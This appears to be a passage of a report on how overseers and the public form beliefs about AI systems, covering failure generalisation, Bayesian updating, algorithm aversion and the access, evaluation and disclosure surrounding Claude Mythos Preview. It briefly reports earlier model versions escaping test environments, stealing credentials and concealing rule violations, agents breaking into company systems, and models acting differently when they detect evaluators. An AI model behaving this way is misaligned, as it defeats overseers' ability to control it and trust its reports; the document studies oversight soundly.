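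Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans for the actions of one member of the group. This is true of how much people's ratings changed, but not of the ratings themselves. Even after reading about a malicious AI, people thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They already knew that some humans sabotage their employers, so they learned little from one more case, but an AI doing so may have been new to them.

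This could explain the result even if people don't see AIs as especially alike. Manoli and colleagues suggest perceived homogeneity as a cause, but they call this speculation and did not measure it. They also can't tell from their results why human spillover disappeared in the second experiment, because they changed several things at once: they gave the assistant a name, broadened the group and asked every participant about both AIs and humans.

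The story was also strange, since chatbots don't normally look for excuses to avoid work. In each experiment, about 18% of recruits failed a check on what they had read, such as whether the assistant was a human or an AI. Manoli and colleagues excluded them, so the remaining participants may have been unusually attentive.

### What people think AI systems are like

An overseer who reasons from the category "AI" also needs some idea of what AI systems are like. Psychologists often describe stereotypes of social groups in terms of warmth (whether the group seems to have good intentions) and competence (whether it seems able to carry them out). A common stereotype of AI is that it is competent but cold. For example, Chen and colleagues' participants rated language models much higher for cognitive capacities such as reasoning than for emotional ones.

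People apply this stereotype when they decide which jobs suit an algorithm. In the research that Longoni and colleagues review, people tend to avoid algorithms for tasks they consider subjective or personal. They are more willing to use one when they want objectivity, need a numerical estimate, or worry about unfair treatment. People are also less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they think an algorithm has no prejudice to act on. An overseer who shares this view could take bias in a system less seriously than the same bias in an official, even though it harms rejected applicants just as much.

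People can see AI as cold without thinking it is bad. In Manoli and colleagues' second experiment, after a story in which nothing went wrong, participants rated AIs in general as more likely than humans in general to do good things, such as saving someone in danger (4.95 versus 4.44). But in the first experiment, chatbot assistants scored lower than human assistants on the same questions (4.36 versus 4.71, averaged over both versions of the story). People may judge AI more favorably when they compare it with humanity as a whole than when they compare it with a human professional.

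Another part of the stereotype is that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, ran four experiments in different settings and again found that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones, which they attribute to this belief. An earlier finding by Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) fits this explanation: people were less averse to an algorithm that had made mistakes when the researchers highlighted its ability to learn. But the belief is a better reason to expect the same system to repeat an error than to expect the error in a different system, which may never have had the fault.

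Recent studies suggest that the negative side of the stereotype is not fixed. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economics questions and found that they did not systematically favour answers from humans. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025) reports that people's tendency to judge algorithms' mistakes more harshly than humans' shrinks or disappears when they read that algorithms usually make the decision in question. If so, people may become more forgiving as AI becomes more common.

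It is harder to say whether this has already happened, because these studies asked different people different questions. Chen and colleagues did repeat their questions and found a small fall in perceived competence, but that doesn't show whether people have come to see AI as warmer or more objective.

### When the inference is justified

Longoni and colleagues use the word "overgeneralize" in their paper's full title because American government agencies either hire various contractors or build their own AI systems, so one agency's system is unlikely to resemble another's. But most of their participants did not know this. Someone who reads a short article about a failure in Michigan might reasonably guess that another state had bought the same product. When the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the participants sensibly expected fewer failures.

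Suppose the official in Ohio knows of 100 earlier audits of benefits systems, ten of which found a serious fault, so before she hears about Michigan she puts the chance of a serious fault in Ohio's system at 10%. If Michigan's system came from a different contractor and shares no code or training data with Ohio's, the news of its fault adds only one case to her count, and her estimate should rise to 11 in 101, or about 10.9%. It should rise even less if she learned of the case from a newspaper, since newspapers rarely report on benefits systems that work. If she knew of only ten earlier audits, one of which had found a fault, the same news would raise her estimate to 2 in 11, or about 18%. So people who know little about AI systems have some reason to change their estimates more after a single failure.

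Now suppose both states use copies of the same model for the same task. The official thinks there is an 80% chance that Michigan's fault is in the model itself, and a 20% chance that it is in something local, such as the way Michigan entered its records. Ohio has the fault too if it is in the model, and Ohio's risk is still about 10% if it is local, so her estimate should be 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1), or 82%. In this case, dismissing the news because it came from another state would be the more serious mistake.

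Many cases fall between these two, because different models can have similar training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) studies how training a model to show one trait changes unrelated traits. For GRPO, a training method that rewards a model for its better answers, the best predictor of these side effects was the side effects GRPO had in other models (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match). Prompting the same model to show the trait predicted them slightly less well (0.52). The study compared only three models, but its results suggest that an overseer can learn something about one model from others trained in the same way.

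Language models can also acquire traits from each other through training data that seems unrelated to those traits, according to research by Anthropic, UC Berkeley and Truthful AI that Brodsky describes in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. An auditor who inspected the data might see no connection between the models.

Systems from different developers do not necessarily fail independently. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes a 2023 study of how the same individuals fared across several models, in fields such as computer vision and speech recognition. The researchers found patterns of failure they would have missed by looking at one model at a time. Developers who share no code may still train their systems on similar data, which can lead the systems to make mistakes about the same people.

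An overseer who wants to know how far to generalise from one system to another needs to know where each came from, but some news stories name only the company. Longoni and colleagues found that people thought it more likely that another algorithm would fail after an algorithm's scandal (5.14 out of 7) than that another brand would fail after a brand's scandal (4.21). If two companies sell the same model under different names, a story that mentions only the brand could lead people to generalise too little.

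## What can overseers learn from developers, evaluators and governments?

An overseer who wants to know how a company built an AI system, and how the system behaved in testing, usually has to start with what the company chooses to disclose. Outside evaluators may add results from their own tests, and officials and journalists may add statements and news stories. By the time the information reaches a voter, several people have decided what to keep and what to leave out.

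Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release, so almost everyone who formed an opinion of it did so without using it.

### From a developer's test to the public

Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Part of its evidence came from a test on the Firefox 147 browser. According to *Overview*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model.

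As the developer, Anthropic decided which results to publish. It had an interest in appearing both careful and ahead of its competitors, and an alarming result could help with both. It also had a good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a working attack would help criminals.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the system card ran to 244 pages and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Few legislators will read a document that long. Those who read a summary depend on someone else's choice of what to include. A summary that gave only the Firefox result would omit the behavior mentioned in the third-party notes, where earlier versions of the model escaped from test environments, stole credentials and covered up rule violations.

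The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. According to AppSec Adventures' blog summary of the same title (2026), Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a range with a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

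AISI doesn't sell AI models, so it had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. But it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with developers.

The press then emphasized different findings from the same tests. AISI had called the model a "step up" over earlier ones. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, reported this but opened by saying that AISI could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Both points were accurate, but someone who read only one could easily become too worried or too relaxed. When AISI published new results in May, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". The article went on to explain that AISI had tested a newer version, but a reader who stopped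 at the first sentence might think the model was improving by itself.

Few members of the public could compare these stories with experience of even an ordinary Anthropic model. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. In February 2026, 49% used chatbots, but only 6% used Claude.

### Who had access to Mythos, and when

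The first public account of the model was a story in Fortune, which came out less than two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic had been using an early version since February, according to the notes in *Claude Mythos Preview*.

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented a programme that let selected organisations use the Mythos model to find and repair flaws in important software. The first partners included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Anthropic also worked with the US government on testing the model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced more partners. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access until September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

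| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 24 February | Anthropic's staff | Early version of Mythos Preview | *Claude Mythos Preview* |
| Before 7 April | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Mediafax |
| From April | About 50 partner organisations | Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| By mid-May | UK AI Security Institute | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Shah |
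| From June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| By 10 September | ENISA | Mythos 5 | Business Standard |
| From 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for a new access programme | Mythos 5.1 and others | Anthropic |

For the first few months, the European Commission had to rely on conversations with Anthropic to learn about Mythos. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that they held "four to five meetings", after which the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, still would not speculate about access. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. At a briefing, Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. He argued that the EU had been right to pass its AI Act,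 but The Decoder concluded that European regulators depend on companies volunteering access.

Anthropic was only partly responsible for the delay. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that White House officials had rejected the company's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides then had to settle the terms, including, according to Mediafax, how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while the agency used the model. Business Standard reports that the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos during the talks and later eased the restrictions.

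Reports even differed on the length of the delay. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the negotiations at five months, a period that reaches back to the April announcement. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counted three months, starting from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that AISI did not get it either, although AISI had been among the first outside the US to test the original. An evaluator's direct evidence goes out of date whenever a developer releases a new version, and the developer decides whether the evaluator can test that version.

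### How well the first reports held up

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was far better at cyberattacks than earlier models and that releasing it to everyone would be dangerous.

AISI's tests support the first. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, AISI had been running its cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with its predecessors on equal terms. In May, the newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. With samples this small, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and a rise from 3 to 6 in 10 could easily be luck (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test). Finishing "Cooling Tower" at all, which no earlier model had done, is stronger evidence of progress.

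Anthropic reported in June that its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, an average of about 200 for each of the first 50 partners. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws an older model or an ordinary security team would have found.

The second claim is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. If the two models did match, Mythos Preview's advantage over its competitors was smaller than the announcement suggested. The objection is weaker as evidence that Mythos was safe to release, because developers usually add safeguards to a public model, and defenders may have used the extra time before GPT-5.5's launch to repair their software.

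By 1 June, CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* was saying that experts' early fears "now seem overstated". But only about 50 partners and a few government bodies had been able to use Mythos by then, so the lack of major attacks in those two months is weak evidence of what would have happened if anyone could have used it.

AISI's question about well-defended systems also remained open. In September, a CNA explainer noted that, according to Anthropic, some Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The break-ins show that such attacks can succeed outside a simulation, but not how well the three companies were defended.

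### What only the developer knows

Overseers have good reason to take developers' reports seriously. According to the third-party notes on the system card, Anthropic's researchers examined the internals of earlier versions of Mythos and found signs of active concealment when the model broke rules. An outsider who saw only the model's outputs could not have made that check. Developers also employ most of the people who know how to test such systems. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

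Hatheway sees this as a reason for concern. She argues that Anthropic may have acted responsibly in withholding Mythos, but that the public should not have to depend on the discretion of a few executives. She notes that pharmaceutical companies must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. Under a similar system, AI developers could still run their own tests, but someone else would have to set the rules and check the results.

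An independent check can be much stronger evidence than a developer's announcement. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is a major advance. She believes the developer would announce a major advance 90% of the time if there were one and 60% of the time if there weren't. The announcement should raise her estimate only to 39%, since 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42) ≈ 0.39. If an independent test also finds a major advance, and such tests detect 90% of real advances and give a false alarm for 10% of other models, her estimate should rise to 85%.

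Independent tests can also make the developer's own reports more informative. If the risk of exposure cut false announcements from 60% to 10%, an announcement alone would raise the regulator's estimate to 79%. Outsiders might not have to test every model, as long as developers expected that any model could be tested.

### What the rules let overseers see

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, is meant to combine developers' knowledge with outside checks. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The aim is to give lawmakers better evidence before they decide on stricter rules.

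According to CNA's explainer, the law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone make biological weapons. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. An overseer can now hold a company to its published plan, but still needs outside evidence to know whether the company followed it.

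A year after the law passed, the Carnegie report still treated some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies such rules should cover, how detailed their published frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report also calls on California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. These choices matter beyond California because the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices. One writer joined Anthropic, another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

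The federal government can see more than California's public can, but it tells people less. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the framework's status in early August. A group led by the National Security Agency was developing it, and the White House had said the framework would be kept secret. The order did not require the group to disclose how it assessed models. Participation was voluntary, although De Mooy suspects that companies took part because resisting would have been worse for them.

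The government had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders could still see some effects of government decisions. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 gradually over two weeks. But a legislator who hears that the government delayed a model can't tell whether officials found a serious danger, needed more time or had a political reason.

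De Mooy accepts that some test methods should stay secret. She points out that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long had public thresholds, even though the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants officials to publish what triggers a review, and at least yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long it took and what they decided. Without this, a company could advertise that its model had completed a government review, and customers could not tell what the model had passed.

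Overseers also can't count on hearing about dangerous behaviour that a company discovers for itself. CNA's explainer found no general duty under US law to disclose such behaviour before it causes harm. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misleads the public about safety. But if a model deceives its testers and no data leaks, no investor loses money and no consumer suffers harm, the company may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

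Lawmakers have debated stronger rules since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. One federal bill would make companies report attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions.

### Auditors inside the company

Outside evaluators can work without a legal right to access, but they then depend on the companies they evaluate. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. According to Hatheway, the companies METR works with also give it computing credits, and organisations without such relationships often can't get full access.

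In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes the plan and asks auditors what they think of it. Evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

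Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view "extremely naive". He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, shares this concern and expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. These objections are in tension, because the conversations that Chiodo thinks auditors need could also make them friends with the staff. Rotating auditors or paying them from an independent fund might help, but neither would settle who decides what counts as proprietary.

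Even an auditor with full access may not see how a model normally behaves. In August, the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to spot.

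Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples would be enough, because they don't help auditors anticipate problems that haven't happened yet. An auditor could reasonably sample ordinary use to check whether the model behaves differently under test, and also design tests for dangers too rare to show up in a sample.

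### Whether official assurances change beliefs

If an overseer publishes a reassuring report, people may not believe it, or may not care. Two experiments give some idea of how the public responds to statements about AI in government, but neither tested an audit certificate or a safety label, so the evidence is indirect.

*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,200 American adults. Each participant read one of eight descriptions of a police AI tool. Either the local sheriff or the FBI used the tool, which was designed either to predict crime or to detect misconduct by officers. The descriptions also gave different information about whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the tool properly. Participants then reported whether they supported the tool, trusted the agency to use it responsibly, and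 would pay more tax or share personal data to help it work.

People clearly preferred the sheriff to the FBI, but the information about resources and expertise made no detectable difference. If about half the participants saw each version, the experiment could have detected an effect of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, so any effect it missed was probably small. An assurance that an agency is competent may therefore do little to sway people who already trust or distrust it. Schiff and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people who can't judge an AI system rely on their trust in whoever uses it.

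Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment in the UK with descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. When a description highlighted gains in efficiency, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When a description explained that people might be unable to understand the AI's decisions, challenge them or go back to the old system, both trust and perceived control fell sharply.

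Officials who want public support have a reason to talk about benefits and keep quiet about risks. Developers may face the same temptation when they write a system card. But if the risks are real, a fall in trust from disclosing them is not necessarily bad.

### How far Americans trust the people in charge

Pew's surveys suggest that many Americans would be sceptical of assurances from either companies or the government. Gottfried and colleagues report how many had little or no confidence in each:

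| Share with little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the government to regulate AI effectively: all adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| In companies to develop and use AI responsibly: all adults | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it. The overall figure for companies stayed the same because Republicans' growing confidence offset Democrats' declining confidence. Views of the government shifted even more between the two surveys, when the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican. People in both parties saw the same advances in AI, so their opposite shifts probably reflect their opinions of the people in charge more than what they had learned about the technology.

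In a November 2026 Pew survey, 33% of American adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). This doesn't show that trust fell after February, because the questions were different. Internationally, the public relations firm Edelman found that trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points going into 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*). Trust in nearly every other kind of institution fell too, so the drop may have little to do with AI.

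Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of its yearly AI Index, reports that 84% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of American adults. For school education, the figures are 61% and 24%. Experts have more direct evidence about AI systems, which is a reason to take their view seriously. But many of them also work for the companies that build these systems, and the poll can't show how much of their optimism comes from their knowledge rather than their employment.

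## How far does direct evidence correct a first impression?

Before an overseer sees a system at work, she has usually formed an opinion of it from news stories, a developer's report or experience with other systems. Probability theory gives a standard for how much she should change that opinion in response to what she sees.

That standard is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

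P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it overall. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, or how strongly a person should believe the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true should not change her belief.

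### Counting imagined answers

Bayes' rule takes a simple form, the Beta-Binomial model, when an overseer is estimating how often a system answers correctly. The model treats her prior as a record of imagined past successes and failures. An overseer who expects a system to be right 80% of the time, but isn't very sure, might have a prior of 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. A more confident colleague with the same expectation might have a prior of 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. To update, each adds the real right and wrong answers she sees to the imagined ones.

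Suppose they watch the system answer ten questions and it gets four right. If both update by Bayes' rule, the first overseer now has 12 right answers out of 20, so her estimate of its accuracy is 60%. Her colleague has 84 out of 110, or about 76%.

A third person starts with the same prior as the first overseer but updates at half the Bayesian rate, so her estimate falls from 80% to 70% instead of 60%. A Bayesian with a prior worth 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones would also end up at 70%, since (24 + 4) / (30 + 10) = 0.7. An observer who knows only that someone moved from 80% to 70% therefore can't tell whether she gave the evidence too little weight or had a strong prior.

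In the model, a mistake should also sometimes count for more than a success. One right answer would raise the first overseer's estimate from 80% to 82% (9 out of 11), while one wrong answer would lower it to 73% (8 out of 11). She expected a right answer, so she learns little from getting one. People who lose more confidence after an error than they gain after a success are not necessarily being unfair.

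Even ideal updating can be slow. If the system's true accuracy is 40%, the first overseer would typically need to see about 70 answers before her estimate came within five percentage points of that figure. Many overseers decide after seeing far fewer answers.

### How fast people update

Biswas and colleagues compared people with this Bayesian standard. They recruited 240 American adults online to work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% in picture questions.

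To distinguish slow updating from a strong prior, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe about the AI if its next answer was right and if it was wrong. Someone who estimates the AI's accuracy at 80%, and would move to 82% after a right answer or 73% after a wrong one, has a prior that carries as much weight as about ten observed answers. If her two replies differed by only three points, her prior would carry as much weight as about thirty.

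Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given their stated priors (a ratio of 0.52). Psychologists have reported similar caution, which they call conservatism, since the 1960s.

The figure of one half is approximate. It comes from only 3,430 belief changes, because the researchers excluded many replies to the hypothetical questions that failed their quality checks, such as those implying that a wrong answer would raise the person's opinion of the AI. Looser rules that kept more of the data gave similar ratios, between 0.47 and 0.49. But people may be poor at predicting how they would react to a single answer, and random errors in their predictions would make their updating look slower than it was.

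Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Part of this may reflect temperament, since some people rate any machine highly. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of trust in automation rated the AI about eight points higher at the start of each task. But temperament can't be the whole explanation, because the order of the tasks was random and the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's starting beliefs in the next, as long as the analysis left out the beliefs they had formed in between.

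Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational choice, which seems too strict because the assistant was the same each time. Someone who has just watched it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. How strong that reason is depends on how closely the two abilities are related. People often misjudge this, partly because they assume that what is hard for a human is hard for an AI.

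### When slow updating is reasonable

The Beta-Binomial model assumes that every answer is an independent sample of how the system normally behaves. Overseers often can't assume this.

A developer who chooses the questions for a demonstration can make a mediocre system look excellent. If the developer would have found ten questions the system could answer whether it was good or bad, ten right answers are almost no evidence of its quality. A regulator who barely changes her mind after such a demonstration is therefore following Bayes' rule.

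Questions can also be too similar. If an auditor asks ten versions of one tax question, a single gap in the system's knowledge could cause every failure, and the ten answers might deserve no more weight than one or two. The half-rate updater in the earlier example in effect gives each real answer a third of the weight of an imagined one, since (8 + 4/3) / (10 + 10/3) = 0.7. That would be sensible if she thought the questions overlapped heavily.

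A third reason for caution is that the overseer may not know which answers were right. An official who can't do the benefits calculation herself may mistake a correct but surprising result for an error.

Participants in the experiment had little reason for these doubts, because the researchers placed the AI's errors at random and revealed the correct answer every time. But people don't usually get evidence this reliable, and the participants may have brought a habit of caution that serves them well elsewhere. An experiment with perfect feedback can show that they update slowly, but not that they would do better in ordinary life by updating faster.

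An overseer should update faster than usual after a developer releases a new version of a model. The confident colleague, whose prior was worth 100 answers, might reasonably cut it to ten answers for the new version. Four right answers out of ten would then lower her estimate to 60% instead of 76%. If she doesn't know the version has changed, she will give her old experience too much weight.

### The same record from an AI, a person and a die

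Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether people read the same track record differently when they think it comes from an AI. They recruited 900 people online in April and May 2025 and analysed the answers of 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records, one at a time, each showing a row of eight successes and failures. For each record, the participant decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

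Three groups saw identical records. The first group was told that the records came from AI models predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, the second that people had made the predictions, and the third that the records came from rolls of a die. A roll counted as a success if it beat an unknown number that was fixed for that record.

People were more likely to count on another success after a record with five or six successes than after one with two or three. The difference was 61 percentage points when they thought a person had made the predictions, 56 points for an AI and 30 points for a die. The small gap between the person and the AI was not significant in a simple comparison of the groups, but it was in a regression that used every individual decision.

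The order of outcomes mattered for the die but made almost no difference on average for AI and human forecasters. When the die's successes came late in the record, people were about 14 points less likely to count on another than when the same successes came early. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck is due to end.

Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", somewhere between a person and a mechanical device. Their results also suggest that people's reactions have little to do with how informative a record is. A die with a fixed target gives useful evidence. If all targets are equally likely, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance of success on the next. Daily share prices are very hard to predict, so eight predictions are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone with a sensible prior, worth perhaps 50 right and 50 wrong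 predictions, would move only from 50% to 52% after six successes in eight. Yet participants reacted about half as much to the die as to the forecasters. They may have thought that only a forecaster can have skill, and overlooked that some of the dice had easier targets than others.

These large reactions are consistent with the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found, because participants could answer only yes or no. A person whose belief rises from 45% to 55% may switch from no to yes, so the experiment can show which source people react to more, but not how far their beliefs moved.

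### Why visible errors can cost an algorithm so much trust

Older research seems to suggest the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who might stop using her GPS after it suggests a bad detour, but would shrug off the mistake if she had chosen the detour herself.

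Five experiments with 2,367 people, some in a university laboratory and others on Amazon Mechanical Turk, tested whether seeing a statistical model's past forecasts changes people's willingness to rely on it. In three of the experiments, participants used application data to forecast how well past students had done on a business degree, and they could also use a model built from the same kind of data. Participants chose whether the model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was another participant. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how a human's had, some saw both and some saw neither. In the first experiment, those who saw forecasts saw 15 of them with the true results.

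The model was more accurate than the humans in every experiment. Yet people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

In one experiment, people changed their minds about an AI too slowly, but in five others, they abandoned an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. There are several ways both findings could be right.

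One possible explanation for the different results is that the studies measured different things. Biswas and colleagues asked participants for a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, while Dietvorst and colleagues asked them to choose between two forecasters. A small change in belief can reverse a choice. Suppose a participant expects to be right 75% of the time and expects the AI to be right 80% of the time. After watching the AI make several mistakes, she lowers her estimate of its accuracy to 70%. She has updated only half as much as a Bayesian would, but she now prefers her own forecasts.

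The two papers also used different standards of comparison. Biswas and colleagues compared people's reactions to an AI with what Bayes' rule prescribes, while Dietvorst and colleagues compared reactions to an algorithm with reactions to a human. People could be slow to lose confidence in a machine and even slower to lose it in a person. If the evidence justified lowering confidence in each from 80% to 60%, someone might lower it to 70% for the machine and 75% for the person. She would be too confident in both but would favour the person.

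People may also disagree about what an error means. The Beta-Binomial model suits a system that everyone expects to be wrong sometimes, but many people think software either works or is broken. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a program works and is right 99.9% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is broken and is right half the time. She expects it to be right about 95% of the time. After a single error, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is broken from 10% to 98%, and her expected accuracy falls to about 51%. Her reaction would look like extreme algorithm aversion, but the problem is her mental model, which leaves out programs that work well and still make mistakes.

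This could explain why the slow updating appeared in an experiment in which people had to state the AI's accuracy as a percentage before they began. The question implies that the AI will sometimes be wrong. Experience with chatbots may have had a similar effect, since by 2026 most users had seen one make a mistake. Participants a decade earlier may have expected more of a statistical model that the instructions described as sophisticated. No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly.

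Finally, some people may avoid an algorithm for reasons other than its accuracy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) reports three further studies by the same researchers, which found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A participant who rejects a forecast she can't change, but accepts the same forecast with a small adjustment, probably wants some control over the result, so her refusal is a poor guide to how accurate she thinks the algorithm is.

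The second part of the experiment by Herold and colleagues also suggests that algorithm aversion is not universal. After the 24 records, participants learned how many of their guesses had been right. The researchers had randomly varied whether the most common guesses would prove correct, so some people did well and others badly. Everyone then chose an AI or a human forecaster for one more round:

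| Records seen first | Chose AI after mostly good results | Chose AI after mostly bad results |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI | 65% | 47% |
| From a human | 75% | 88% |

Bad results made participants who started with an AI forecaster more likely to try a human one, and vice versa. People did not turn away from the AI significantly more than from the human. But the results measured whether participants guessed correctly how the forecasters would do. Someone who wrongly guessed that an AI would fail got a bad result even though the AI did well, so this is a weaker test of how people react to an AI's errors.

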